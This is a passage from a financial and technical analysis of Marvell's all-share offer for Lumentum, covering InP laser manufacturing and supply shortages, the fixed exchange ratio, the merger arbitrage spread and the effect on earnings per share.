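Engineers next pattern the wafer by etching a narrow channel to guide the light, adding metal contacts, and cutting a fine grating that makes the laser emit a single wavelength. For light of 1,310 nm, the grating repeats about every 205 nm. They then thin the wafer to about a tenth of a millimeter and snap it along the crystal's natural planes so that the broken ends act as mirrors. Nobody can place the break to within 205 nm, so each chip ends at a random point in the grating's cycle. As a result, some chips emit two wavelengths or too little power. Coatings on the ends reduce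 the problem.

An ordinary laser has no mirrors until the wafer is cleaved, so the maker has paid for nearly all of the processing before it can fully test the laser. Lasers that pass then go through burn-in, in which the maker runs them hot and at high current to find the ones that would fail early.

These losses multiply, as they do in co-packaged optics. Raising the share of chips that pass each of five stages from 90% to 95% gives about 30% more lasers from the same factory. Improving yield is therefore the quickest way to add supply. In Lumentum's *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from 11 August, Hurlston said output in Japan was running well ahead of expectations.

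New production lines take much longer. Reactors take a long time to arrive, and engineers have to prove each laser design again on every new machine. Customers also want lifetime tests, which commonly run 2,000 to 5,000 hours, or three to seven months. Hurlston told Bloomberg in October 2026 that a company like Lumentum needs three to five years to build new capacity, according to 张 in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%*.

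### Lasers with and without a modulator

Lumentum's best-established data center laser is the electro-absorption modulated laser, or EML, which combines a laser and a modulator on one InP chip. The laser stays on, and the voltage across the modulator controls how much of the light it absorbs. The two parts need different crystal layers, so the maker usually etches away part of the first set and grows a second beside it. The extra growth adds cost and another source of defects. Each EML serves one lane, so a 1.6 Tb/s module needs eight.

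A continuous-wave (CW) laser only produces steady light, which a separate silicon circuit modulates. The chip is simpler, and its light can feed several lanes. Lumentum once expected to earn clearly better margins on EMLs, but Hurlston said in August that a smaller CW chip had closed much of the gap. He also said that customers pay extra for Lumentum's CW lasers because they vary little from chip to chip, which lets transceiver makers discard fewer modules.

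Co-packaged optics need a much stronger CW laser. Lumentum's reaches 400 milliwatts, or 50 milliwatts per lane when split across eight lanes, before losses in the fiber connections and modulators. High power is difficult because heat makes the chip less efficient and intense light can damage its end faces. Lumentum uses the same basic design for the weaker lasers that will sit inside some near-packaged optical engines. Wupen Yuen, who runs Lumentum's business units, said these engines would carry about 6.4 Tb/s, four times as much as the newest pluggable modules, so wasted heat becomes a serious problem.

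The high-power lasers are central to the case for the merger but still a small business. In August, Hurlston expected them to bring in about $50 million a quarter by the end of 2026 and more than $100 million in the first quarter of 2027. The $50 million would equal about 4% of Lumentum's latest quarterly revenue.

### Lumentum's plants and plans

Most of the recent growth has come from Japan, where Lumentum has two InP fabs. One, in Sagamihara near Tokyo, came with its 2018 purchase of Oclaro, which had inherited optical research from Hitachi. 张 reports that Lumentum has raised capacity at its main Tokyo-area plant twelvefold in two years and plans to spend at least another $350 million there and at neighboring facilities. It has also finished expanding its plant at Caswell in England.

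Early in 2026 Lumentum was partway through a 40% increase in InP capacity that it had planned to spread over three quarters. It completed more than half of the increase in the first of those quarters, according to Statementdog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In August it still expected to ship over 50% more EMLs in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

The largest addition will be in Greensboro, North Carolina. Lumentum (2026) announced that it had acquired a working 240,000-square-foot plant there from the chipmaker Qorvo, along with experienced staff, to make CW and ultra-high-power lasers. *Lumentum to fabricate InP lasers at major new US fab* (2026) gives the reported price as $18 million. The plant will use 6-inch wafers. Many of the tools are already in place, but Lumentum has to convert the plant from gallium arsenide, another compound semiconductor. It expects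 the first revenue in early 2028, about two years after the purchase, and full production between late 2028 and 2029.

*Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026) gives a total of five InP fabs. The fifth is Greensboro, so the total overstates Lumentum's current production capacity.

Lumentum may well have the world's largest InP capacity, but nobody has published the wafer or laser counts needed to confirm it. 金融界 makes the claim without giving a source. The closest statement from Lumentum itself seems to be from a March 2026 company event, where Hurlston called its capacity industry-leading, according to MarketBeat. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) independently ranks Lumentum as the leading supplier of InP lasers, especially EMLs, but that concerns its sales rather than its capacity. James says that Lumentum and its American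 rival Coherent together hold most of the world's capacity, but that doesn't establish which has more.

### How large the shortage is

Hurlston said in a Bloomberg interview in Tokyo on 9 October 2026 that Lumentum's optical components in general were sold out into early 2029. Later reports narrowed this to lasers, and Holloway (2026), in *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029*, also describes demand as sold out "through 2029", which would add most of a year.

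The date Hurlston gives has moved quickly. In March the company had sold out to the end of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum CEO* (2026). Stocktwits' *Lumentum Stock Set For Fresh Peak* reports that in April he expected to fill the order book through 2028 within two quarters. The order book grew from about 21 months in March to about 27 months in October, even though Lumentum was adding capacity throughout.

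The size of the shortage depends on the product. TechInsights estimates 2025 demand for InP lasers at roughly 30% above Lumentum's capacity. In August Hurlston said the gap for EMLs had not narrowed, while Lumentum had fallen much further behind on high-power lasers because customers had raised their orders. In October he said Lumentum would be unable to meet about 70% of demand for some products until the following year, and about 30% for others until 2028. He did not name the products, but high-power lasers are probably among the worst affected.

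These figures come from a seller, and unmet orders can exaggerate real demand. Yuen said that customers facing a shortage build with whichever type of laser they can get. A customer that orders both types, or orders from two suppliers, may later cancel one of the orders. Long-term contracts make this less likely, and Lumentum had committed all of its EML output through the end of 2027 under such contracts.

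Estimates for the whole industry are much less reliable, and they contradict each other. The investor blog abhayterminal, in *the indium phosphide squeeze*, cites demand of 2 million InP devices a year against capacity of 600,000, while TrendForce's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* (2026) describes orders for hundreds of millions of devices. There is better evidence from Coherent that the shortage extends beyond Lumentum. Its chief executive, Jim Anderson, has also said that a lack of InP lasers held back the company's data center sales.

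### Other makers, substrates and export licenses

Coherent already uses 6-inch InP wafers in production in Sherman, Texas, about two years before Lumentum expects revenue from its own 6-inch line. Coherent has begun building an expansion there, according to NVIDIA's *Coherent Breaks Ground on Expanded Texas Facility, Scaling AI’s Optical Backbone*. Broadcom and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric also make InP lasers.

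Chinese companies, including Yuanjie, are adding capacity, mostly for CW lasers. Hurlston, who has an interest in playing down these competitors, told analysts in August that he had seen no effect on Lumentum's results and that some of the companies announcing large volumes were not yet delivering. His argument is stronger for EMLs and high-power lasers, which are harder to make, than for ordinary CW lasers.

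More laser fabs will also need more substrates. The main suppliers are Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals in Japan and AXT, an American company that makes its wafers in China. Lumentum relied mainly on a Japanese supplier until the surge in high-power orders led it to sign an agreement with AXT in mid-2026. Hurlston said supply was comfortable for the moment but might not be in a quarter or two.

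Relying on AXT carries a political risk. Since February 2025, China has required export licenses for indium phosphide and for two indium compounds used in crystal growth, trimethylindium and triethylindium. Delays in granting these licenses have held back AXT's sales. China also refines most of the world's indium, a by-product of zinc. Marvell would still not control the supply of wafers and indium to Lumentum's laser factories if it owned them.

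### Light sources that could ease the shortage

Silicon photonics is the nearest option, though it still needs InP. A 1.6 Tb/s module that splits light among silicon modulators can use two to four CW lasers instead of eight EMLs. Hurlston accepts that CW lasers will take a significant share of these modules, and Lumentum has moved some of its production to CW lasers. He expects EMLs to regain share at 3.2 Tb/s, where silicon modulators struggle to switch fast enough. Silicon photonics therefore makes the supply of InP go further and makes it easier for new laser makers to enter the market, but Lumentum can sell both types of laser.

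Quantum-dot lasers could replace InP lasers in some links. They produce light in tiny islands of indium arsenide, usually on gallium arsenide wafers, which are cheaper and easier to obtain in large sizes. The islands trap electrons, so the laser works well at high temperatures and tolerates stray reflections. Manufacturers can also grow them on silicon with less harm from defects, because a defect affects only the islands near it. Their main drawbacks are that each dot layer amplifies light weakly, making high power harder to reach, and that few factories make them in volume.

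VCSELs, the small surface-emitting lasers that Kohli and Teissier favor, also use gallium arsenide. Their mirrors are part of the grown layers, so the maker can test the lasers before cutting the wafer, which avoids much of the waste in InP manufacture. Most emit at around 850 nm into wide-core fiber and reach about 100 meters, enough for scale-up. Lumentum already makes VCSELs for facial recognition. On the merger call, management named very small VCSELs, packaged with Marvell's electronics, as a later opportunity for links inside the chip package. If VCSELs displace InP there, the combined company could still supply the light source, but its InP fabs would be worth less.

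Links built with microLEDs would need no lasers. These tiny gallium nitride lights each carry only a few gigabits per second, so a link uses hundreds side by side. This suits the slow, parallel connections at a processor's edge and could remove the need for a fast SerDes. Microsoft and the start-up Avicena are developing such links for distances of up to tens of meters. LED light spreads out and contains a range of colors, so microLEDs can't replace lasers between distant racks or buildings.

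Only silicon photonics is likely to affect the shortage much before the deal closes. The other technologies are a greater threat in the 2030s, when Marvell would own the factories.

### Owning the factories or signing a contract

Analysts on the 2 November investor call asked whether Marvell was buying Lumentum at the height of a shortage. Murphy replied that tight supply was not the reason for doing the deal now, 金融界 reports. But the companies' reasons for the deal, listed in Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*, include Lumentum's InP manufacturing and a plan to "strengthen strategic supply". On the same call, Hurlston described Lumentum's InP capacity as among the scarcest and most valuable manufacturing assets in the chip industry. Murphy's answer was about timing, so it doesn't strictly contradict these statements,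 but secure access to lasers is clearly part of what Marvell would be paying for.

A contract could provide much of that access. Nvidia has promised Lumentum multibillion-dollar purchases alongside a $2 billion investment, without acquiring the company. Lumentum's recent agreements for pump lasers, which power the amplifiers on long fiber routes, mostly last three years. They set prices in advance, and most require the customer to pay even if it doesn't take the lasers. Some customers also help pay for new equipment. Marvell already funds dedicated production lines at its suppliers and plans to invest billions more with them after the merger. It could have offered Lumentum similar terms for a small fraction of $115 billion.

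Ownership would let Marvell decide what the factories make after existing contracts run out. It could choose how to divide reactors between EMLs and high-power lasers, start work on a new laser before any outside customer ordered it, and design its drivers around measurements that Lumentum might not share with a customer. No rival could outbid it when a contract came up for renewal. Marvell would also keep the profit on each laser. A three-year contract offers few of these benefits, which matter most if lasers stay scarce into the 2030s.

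The lasers would reach Marvell slowly. The deal would close in the first half of 2028, when, by Hurlston's account, customers will already have claimed nearly everything Lumentum can make until early 2029. The Greensboro plant will add output that year, but Nvidia will be a customer there, according to Converge Digest, and Lumentum has been offering the remaining capacity to others under long-term contracts, which Marvell would have to honor. Building its own fab would probably take even longer. Such a project takes three to five years, so one begun in November 2026 would deliver between late 2029 and late 2031, and Marvell would first have to learn to make lasers.

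The factories cost little compared with the $115 billion price of the deal. Lumentum spent $167 million on capital equipment and buildings in the quarter to June 2026, which was about 17% of its revenue and about twice what it spent two quarters earlier. That is roughly $670 million a year, which its profits easily cover. Marvell would mostly be paying for trained people, proven processes and an established position with customers, which are much harder to buy separately than an $18 million plant.

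The greater cost would come if demand fell. A fab's staff, equipment and maintenance cost nearly as much when it is half empty as when it is full. Lumentum's non-GAAP gross margin rose from about 38% to 50% in the year to June 2026, partly because its factories were fuller, and it would fall again if they emptied. In August 2024, after a similar slump, Lumentum reported a sharp fall in annual sales and a net loss of close to $550 million while it was still investing in InP capacity, according to *Lumentum builds InP laser chip capacity for future growth* (2024). A purchase contract would also cost Marvell money in a slump, but only up to the amount it had promised to buy. As the owner, Marvell would have to keep paying for the factories or close them.

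## What Lumentum shareholders are paid under a fixed share ratio

The dollar value of Marvell's all-share offer moves with Marvell's share price. The offer was worth $1,132 per Lumentum share at the closing prices of 28 October 2026 and about $657 by early December.

### Where the premium comes from

Each Lumentum share would become 4.5 Marvell shares, so

$$\text{value per Lumentum share} = 4.5 \times \text{Marvell's share price}$$

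Lumentum shareholders receive 4.5 Marvell shares for each share they own, so every $1 change in Marvell's price changes the offer by $4.50 per share. The headline offer of $1,132 uses Marvell's unaffected price. Dividing it by 4.5 gives about $251.60, which matches the actual close of $251.65. The companies put the premium at 23.9%, which implies an unaffected price of about $914 for Lumentum. *Marvell's $115 Billion Deal Has Lost More Than a Third* (Ehsan, 2026) gives it as $913.95.

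At those prices, one Lumentum share was worth 3.63 Marvell shares. Marvell offered 4.5 shares for each one, a premium of 23.9%.

Lumentum's shares traded at $913.95 before the talks became public. Marvell's offer of 4.5 of its own shares for each Lumentum share is worth more than that only while Marvell trades above $203.10. Marvell closed at $196.40 on Friday 30 October, the last trading day before the announcement. When the companies published the 23.9% premium on Monday morning, the offer was therefore already worth about 3% less than Lumentum's price before the talks became public. It was worth 5.1% more than Lumentum's Friday close of $840.70.

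The companies' announcement gives 28 October as the date of the unaffected prices, though some reports, including Dina's, give 29 October. The prices also rule out the later date, because Marvell fell about 13% on 29 October and 4.5 of its shares were worth only about $985 at that day's close. The mix-up probably arose because Bloomberg's report came after trading ended on 28 October.

### No protection against a fall

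Companies that pay in shares can limit how much the value of an offer changes before closing. One method is a collar, which adjusts the ratio when the buyer's share price moves outside a set range. Another is a walk-away right, which lets the target cancel if the buyer's shares fall too far. Ehsan reports that this agreement has no collar or price protection, and that the ratio changes only if the number or type of shares changes. For example, if Marvell split each of its shares in two, the ratio would double to 9.

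Lumentum apparently has no right to walk away if Marvell's share price falls, since such a right would count as price protection. 金融界 lists the events that would require one company to pay the other a termination fee, and a fall in Marvell's share price is not among them. Lumentum's shareholders can still vote against the deal if they think the shares on offer are worth too little.

Marvell had good reason not to promise a fixed dollar amount. If its stock traded at about $146, as it did in early December, Marvell would have to issue 7.75 shares instead of 4.5 to deliver $1,132 per Lumentum share. Lumentum's owners would then hold about 46% of the combined company instead of 33%. Marvell couldn't easily make up the difference in cash, since Ehsan puts its cash at $3.9 billion and its debt at $5.0 billion.

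Under a fixed ratio, Lumentum's owners would receive a set share of the combined company, whatever its value. They would also gain if Marvell's share price rose. If it reached $321.87, the average analyst target in early November, the offer would be worth about $1,448 per Lumentum share, though Ehsan thinks most of those targets predate the deal. Hurlston was still defending the share swap on 20 November, when the German site finanzen.net published *Lumentum-Aktie im Minus* (2026).

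### Three valuations of one company

Press reports on the day of the announcement valued Lumentum at about $76 billion, $102.54 billion and $115 billion. The figures differ because they are based on different prices and share counts.

| Figure | Price per share | Shares counted |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, $76 billion | $840.70, the close on 30 October | About 90 million |
| Equity value, $102.54 billion | $1,132, the headline offer | About 91 million |
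| Enterprise value, $115 billion | $1,132, the headline offer | About 101 million, plus debt minus cash |

The first two figures count only existing shares. The third seems to use the diluted count, which also includes promised shares. Lumentum reported an adjusted profit of $461.1 million, or $4.57 a share, for its latest quarter, which implies 100.9 million diluted shares. At $1,132 each, those shares are worth $114.2 billion. The roughly 10 million extra shares account for $11.7 billion of the $12.5 billion gap between the equity value and the enterprise value. That leaves about $0.8 billion for debt minus cash, but this is a rough estimate because the $115 billion is rounded and the share count is a quarterly average.

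Some of the extra shares come from Lumentum's sale of 2,876,415 convertible preferred shares to Nvidia, recorded in a March filing (Lumentum, 2026). If each converts into one ordinary share, they make up more than a quarter of the difference. The rest probably come from staff awards and bonds that holders can exchange for shares. Nvidia paid $2 billion, or about $695 per preferred share. On the same assumption, the offer in early December was worth less per share than that.

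Ehsan instead treats the whole gap as about $12 billion of debt. The diluted share count fits the figures better, because it can be calculated from Lumentum's own results and leaves little of the gap unexplained. The choice affects the estimate of how far the deal's value has fallen. Debt stays the same when Marvell's shares fall, so Ehsan estimates an enterprise value of $75 billion to $77 billion at 4 November prices. Using 100.9 million shares and $0.8 billion of net debt, the value was about $73 billion. By early December it was about $67 billion, 42% below the announced figure.

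### Checking the ownership split

The diluted share count also helps to check the 67/33 split. Marvell would issue 4.5 shares for each of Lumentum's 100.9 million, or about 454 million in total. Equibles, a site that collects company filings, lists 874.8 million Marvell shares in July 2026. On those numbers, Lumentum's owners would hold 34% of the combined company, slightly more than the 33% the companies give.

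The companies calculated the split on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares Marvell has promised but not yet issued. A 33% stake for Lumentum's owners implies about 922 million diluted Marvell shares, 47 million more than in July. Because the companies rounded the percentage, the true difference could be from 26 million to 68 million. Staff awards could account for part of it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell Rises 3% After Monday's 7% Drop* (2026) names two other sources, Marvell's preferred stock and a warrant that gives a hyperscaler the right to buy Marvell shares. Using undiluted counts for both companies gives Lumentum's owners 32%. The announced split is therefore consistent with the share counts.

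### The share prices, day by day

| Date (2026) | Marvell's share price | Value of 4.5 shares | Compared with Lumentum's unaffected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | $251.65 | $1,132 | +23.9% |
| 30 October | $196.40 | $884 | −3.3% |
| 2 November | $171.41 | $771 | −15.6% |
| 4 November | $159.80 | $719 | −21.3% |
| 16 November | $145.36 | $654 | −28.4% |
| Early December | About $146 | About $657 | −28.1% |

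Lumentum's shares lost nearly all of their 28 October after-hours gain the next day. They fell about 9% on Friday 30 October to $840.70, which implies a Thursday close of about $924, 1% above the unaffected price. Marvell's shares fell about 13% on Thursday and another 10% on Friday.

On Monday 2 November, after the announcement, both companies' shares fell, and the losses grew during the day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell Slides 3%, Lumentum Drops 6% on $115 Billion All-Stock Merger Deal* (2026) gives morning prices of $190.43 for Marvell and $788.51 for Lumentum. By the close, Marvell had lost 12.7% and Lumentum had lost 18.6%, to $684.40, which is unusual for a company that has just received a takeover offer. The offer was then worth about $771 per share, more than Lumentum's market price but well below its unaffected price.

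Neither stock moved much on Tuesday. On Wednesday 4 November, Marvell fell 7.1% and Lumentum fell 7.9% to $626.75. The Information's *Lumentum Sell-Off After Marvell Offer Raises Chance of Alternate Bid* attributes Lumentum's fall to an election-driven sell-off of the stocks that had gained most from AI data centers.

Marvell's shares fell 7% on 16 November, when chip shares dropped ahead of Nvidia's results. The next day Marvell recovered about 3% and Lumentum about 5%. On 1 December Marvell reported its quarterly results, raised its revenue goal for fiscal 2028 and moved the deal's expected closing from the first half of 2028 to the end of 2027. Moadel (2026) reports in *Marvell Falls 6% Despite Raised Outlook as Jefferies Cuts Price Target* that both shares still fell about 6% the next morning, when Marvell traded at $143.90, and links the fall to analysts' doubts about Marvell's long-range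 targets.

*Marvell Market Value Falls $140 Billion, Cutting Lumentum Deal’s Implied Value* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the $657 figure for early December. After the talks became public, Marvell's share price fell from $251.65 to $146, a loss of $92 billion on about 875 million shares. The $140 billion in the title is larger, probably because it is measured from a higher price earlier in the year.

### How much of the fall the deal explains

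Marvell's shares would have fallen somewhat even if investors had thought the merger neither good nor bad for the two businesses. A premium moves value from the buyer's owners to the target's. If the deal were certain to close and the combined company were worth exactly the sum of its parts at 28 October prices, each Marvell share would be worth

$$\frac{922 \times \$251.65 + 100.9 \times \$913.95}{922 + 454} \approx \$236$$

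with the share counts in millions. That is a fall of about 6%. Lumentum's owners would receive 4.5 of these shares, worth about $1,060, a gain of 16%.

By 30 October Marvell had lost 22% and Lumentum 8%. Their combined market value had fallen by about $56 billion, which a transfer between their shareholders can't explain. Investors may have expected the merger to destroy value, or taken it as a sign that Marvell's prospects on its own were worse than they had thought. 24/7 Wall St. notes that the big technology companies' earnings that week had raised doubts about AI spending, so some of the loss may have been unrelated to the deal. The best evidence that the deal played a large part is that Marvell fell within hours of Bloomberg's report, while Lumentum rose.

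The evidence is weaker for the days after the announcement. Between the closes of 30 October and 4 November, Marvell fell 18.6%. The VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a broad fund of chip shares, fell 11.2%, and Ehsan concludes that the chip sell-off doesn't fully explain Marvell's fall. But Lumentum's rival Coherent also fell 18.6%. Coherent is a closer comparison than the fund because its shares depend on the same spending on optical links, though the merger may have affected it too. It was up 2% to 3% on the morning of the announcement, so its losses came later. Lumentum's 25% fall over the same days stands out more than Marvell's.

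Later in November the wider market mattered more. On 17 November Marvell gained 3% and Broadcom, which competes with it in custom AI chips and networking, gained 2%. But the fall on 2 December was mostly specific to Marvell and Lumentum, which each lost 6% while Nvidia lost 1% and Broadcom was only slightly lower.

The comparisons suggest that the deal caused much of the initial 22% fall, while sector-wide selling caused most of the losses on 4 and 16 November. Marvell had also risen sharply before these falls, and on the morning of 2 December it was still up 70% for the year, about twice the 35.9% gain that EconoTimes gives for the PHLX Semiconductor index, a common measure of chip shares.

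### Why Lumentum trades below the offer

At the close on 4 November, 4.5 Marvell shares were worth $719.10 and a Lumentum share cost $626.75, 12.8% less. The gap had been 8% on the morning of the announcement and 11.3% at that day's close.

Traders called merger arbitrageurs try to profit from such gaps. They buy one Lumentum share for $626.75, then borrow 4.5 Marvell shares and sell them for $719.10. If the deal closes, they receive 4.5 Marvell shares for their Lumentum share, use them to replace the borrowed ones, and keep the $92.35 difference, before costs. If the deal fails, Lumentum's shares may drop while Marvell's rise, and the traders could lose money on both.

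24/7 Wall St. attributes the gap to doubts about Marvell's shares as payment, the long wait and the antitrust review. Doubts about the shares explain less than they seem to, because investors who have them can sell, which lowers both Marvell's price and the value of the offer. The wait also matters less than in a cash deal, because Marvell's share price already reflects what investors will pay now to own a share in 2028. Arbitrageurs still bear some cost from the wait, since they have to tie up capital and pay to borrow Marvell's shares.

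That leaves the risk that the deal fails. If *p* is the chance that it closes and *F* is Lumentum's share price if it doesn't, a simple estimate is

$$p = \frac{\text{Lumentum's price} - F}{4.5 \times \text{Marvell's price} - F}$$

The answer depends heavily on *F*, which nobody knows. The table uses the closing prices of 4 November. The last column assumes that arbitrageurs want a return of 5% a year until the end of March 2028, the middle of the period the companies had then given for completing the deal.

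| Lumentum's price if the deal fails | Implied chance of closing | With a 5% yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 71% | 84% |
| $500 | 58% | 74% |
| $580 | 34% | 51% |
| $620 | 7% | 13% |

The lowest price is not far above the roughly $370 at which Lumentum began the year. Lumentum would trade at $580 if it were again worth 3.63 Marvell shares and Marvell stayed at $159.80. Small changes in the assumed price affect the implied chance most when that price is near the market price. Raising it from $580 to $620 cuts the implied chance from about one in three to one in fourteen.

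The formula has no sensible answer for some plausible prices. If Lumentum had fallen only as much as Coherent after 30 October, it would have been worth about $684 on 4 November. The offer was worth $719, so investors could have expected at least $684 whether or not the deal closed, yet Lumentum traded at $626.75. Either investors thought Lumentum would do worse than Coherent without the merger, or the gap reflects something other than the risk that the deal would fail.

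One likely reason is that Marvell's share price depends on whether the deal closes. If investors think a Marvell share would be worth $150 with Lumentum and $175 without it, the price of $159.80 lies between the two. Lumentum's owners would then receive Marvell stock worth $675 per Lumentum share at closing, rather than $719, and this difference accounts for almost half of the gap. The formula would understate the chance of closing, because that part of the gap would come from investors' dislike of the merger, not from doubt that it will happen.

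The gap suggests few investors expected a better offer soon. The Information argued in early November that the fall in Lumentum's share price made a rival bid more likely, because another buyer could then outbid Marvell for less money. If many investors had agreed, they would probably have bid Lumentum's shares up toward or above $719.

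## Whether the deal is worth its price to Marvell

The deal is worth its price to Marvell's shareholders only if their 67% of the combined company is worth more than all of Marvell would have been on its own. That depends heavily on how fast Lumentum's profit grows, because the price is very high compared with its current earnings.

### The latest results

Lumentum published its results on 2 November, the morning of the merger announcement, and Marvell followed on 1 December. The table combines figures from 金融界, 24/7 Wall St. and SmartArena. Margins and profits are non-GAAP.

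| | Lumentum, quarter to 26 September 2026 | Marvell, quarter to 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.263 billion | $3.155 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 136.5% | 52% |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 26% | 15% |
| Gross margin | 53.2% | 58.4% |
| Operating margin | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| Profit | $461 million | $1,025 million |
| Earnings per share | $4.57 | $1.11 |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $1.575–1.625 billion | $3.705–4.095 billion |

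Lumentum's gross margin, which subtracts only the cost of making its products, is lower than Marvell's, but its operating margin is higher. Research, sales and administration take up about 21% of Marvell's revenue and only 11% of Lumentum's.

Lumentum's profit is also rising much faster. Earnings per share rose 41% in three months, from the $3.23 that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q4 2026* (2026) reports for the previous quarter. The investment research group Dolphin Research, writing in 虎嗅网's *Lumentum财报超预期并宣布与Marvell全股票合并后股价大跌* (2026), attributes about 60% of the latest quarter's added revenue to systems such as transceivers and optical circuit switches. Component sales can't grow as freely until large new laser capacity arrives in early 2028. Dolphin puts the gross margin on data center laser chips at about 65%, so Lumentum's most profitable products have the least room to grow in 2027. This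 hasn't hurt margins yet, since Lumentum expects an operating margin above 45% next quarter.

Lumentum's GAAP net loss of $6.94 billion for fiscal 2026 is no use for valuing the company. *Financial Analysis of Lumentum, August 2026* (2026) traces the loss to a non-cash charge of $7.76 billion. Free cash flow, the cash left after investment in plant and equipment, was $300 million, the first positive figure in three years. Marvell's headline price is about 380 times that amount, though a company building factories this quickly will always look expensive on free cash flow.

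### Why one price can be 62 or 33 times earnings

Multiplying Lumentum's latest quarter by four gives yearly sales of $5.05 billion and yearly earnings of $18.28 a share. The announced price is 23 times those sales and 62 times those earnings, or about 79 times GAAP earnings.

Hsiao, writing in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, reports a price of 33 times forward earnings, the profit that analysts expect in a coming year. At $1,132 a share, that implies a profit of about $34 a share, nearly double the current yearly rate. Dolphin uses a target of $40 a share for Lumentum's fiscal year ending June 2028, which would make the price 28 times earnings. The $34 is therefore probably a forecast for a slightly earlier period, such as calendar 2027.

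Such a forecast isn't absurd. Lumentum expects about $1.6 billion in revenue next quarter at a 45% operating margin. If interest and tax take the same proportion as before, it would earn roughly $6.16 a share, a yearly rate of almost $25. To earn $34 a share in a year, it would need to average about $8.60 a quarter, or 40% more, and for most of 2027 it would have to do so without much new laser capacity.

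A high multiple costs Marvell less than it would cost a cash buyer, because investors also valued Marvell's shares highly. The comparison below uses the unaffected prices of 28 October and fully diluted share counts.

| | Lumentum before the talks, $914 | Lumentum at the offer, $1,132 | Marvell, $251.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise value compared with latest sales × 4 | 18.4 times | 22.8 times | 18.5 times |
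| Share price compared with latest earnings × 4 | 50 times | 62 times | 57 times |
| Share price compared with next quarter's expected earnings × 4 | 37 times | 46 times | 43 times |

Before the talks, Lumentum's shares cost slightly less than Marvell's for each dollar of profit, but the premium made them slightly more expensive. The later fall in Marvell's share price doesn't change this comparison, because the value of the offer falls in proportion. With Marvell's shares at $146, it would be paying about 36 times Lumentum's current earnings with shares that trade at 33 times its own.

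### What each new share would earn

The companies expect the deal to be accretive in its first year, meaning that it would raise Marvell's earnings per share. Lumentum earned $4.57 a share, and Marvell would issue 4.5 shares for each Lumentum share, which comes to about $1.02 of earnings for each new Marvell share. Marvell earned $1.11 on each existing share. On these figures, the deal would slightly lower Marvell's earnings per share before any savings.

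Marvell's profit and earnings per share imply about 923 million diluted shares, and the deal would add about 454 million. In millions of dollars and shares, the combined figure for the quarter would be

$$\frac{1{,}025 + 461}{923 + 454} \approx \$1.08$$

That is 2.8% below $1.11, and the premium accounts for the entire decrease. Without it, at 3.63 Marvell shares for each Lumentum share, each new share would have brought in $1.26, and the deal would have raised earnings per share by about 4% even without savings.

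The companies also promise more than $1 billion a year in cost synergies, the savings from running two companies as one. Savings of $1 billion a year are $250 million a quarter, or about $212 million after 15% tax. Adding that raises the combined figure to $1.23, 11% above Marvell alone. About $200 million a year in savings would be enough to break even.

| Case | Marvell alone | Combined, no savings | Combined, full savings |
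|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | $1.11 | $1.08 (−3%) | $1.23 (+11%) |
| Next quarter's forecasts | $1.47 | $1.44 (−2%) | $1.59 (+8%) |
| Latest quarter, with Lumentum's gross margin back at 38% | $1.11 | $0.96 (−14%) | $1.11 (no change) |

The second row uses the middle of Marvell's guidance and the $6.16 estimate for Lumentum. The savings matter less in that row because both companies would earn more. In the third row, Lumentum's gross margin returns to about its mid-2025 level, before the laser shortage and fuller factories raised it. Lumentum's operating profit would fall by more than a third, and Marvell would need all of the promised savings just to get back to where it started.

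The promise of first-year accretion is therefore believable but doesn't prove much. "Year one" starts at closing, when both companies' profits will be quite different from today's. 金融界 reports that Murphy now refers to the first full year after closing. The savings figure is also a run rate, the level the companies expect to reach eventually, so they may save less than $1 billion in that year.

Under GAAP, the deal would look slightly accretive before purchase accounting, because Lumentum's profit comes to $0.79 for each new share against Marvell's $0.75. After closing, Marvell would have to record Lumentum's technology and customer relationships as assets and write them off over several years. If it assigned them a hypothetical $30 billion and a ten-year life, the charge would be $3 billion a year, equal to most of the two companies' current combined GAAP profit of $4.2 billion. The charge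 uses no cash, and non-GAAP earnings exclude it, but it represents part of what Marvell's shareholders gave up to get Lumentum.

### Savings compared with the premium

At unaffected prices, the premium is $218 on each of 100.9 million diluted Lumentum shares, or about $22 billion. Marvell's shareholders break even only if the merger creates at least that much value. Lumentum's shareholders would own a third of the combined company, so they would receive a third of any gain but also bear a third of the premium's cost.

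Cost savings alone probably don't cover the $22 billion. Savings of $1 billion a year come to about $850 million after tax. An investor who wants an 8% annual return would pay $10.6 billion for that income if it lasted forever and never grew. To be worth $22 billion, the savings would have to grow by a little over 4% a year forever, and they won't start until the deal closes.

Marvell would pay the premium with about 88 million extra shares, whose value fell from $22 billion at $251.65 a share to about $12.8 billion at $146. If each Lumentum share would still be worth 3.63 Marvell shares without the deal, the cost savings would now cover most of the premium.

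Dan Durn, Marvell's chief financial officer, said on the 2 November call that most of the savings would come from the cost of goods sold, 金融界 reports. Based on their latest results, the two companies' combined production costs are about $7.6 billion a year, so $1 billion is 13% of the total. That would be a lot to cut at current volumes, but it would be easier by 2028, when sales should be far higher.

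If Lumentum already buys Marvell's DSPs for its transceivers, supplying them internally would save the group nothing, because Lumentum's costs and Marvell's revenue would fall by the same amount. Replacing another company's DSPs with Marvell's would produce a real saving, as would combining orders for packaging, testing and materials.

### The $550 billion market

In their announcement, Marvell and Lumentum estimated that the combined company's total addressable market (TAM) would be $550 billion in 2030. That figure covers all sales that year in the markets the company could serve, including its competitors' sales.

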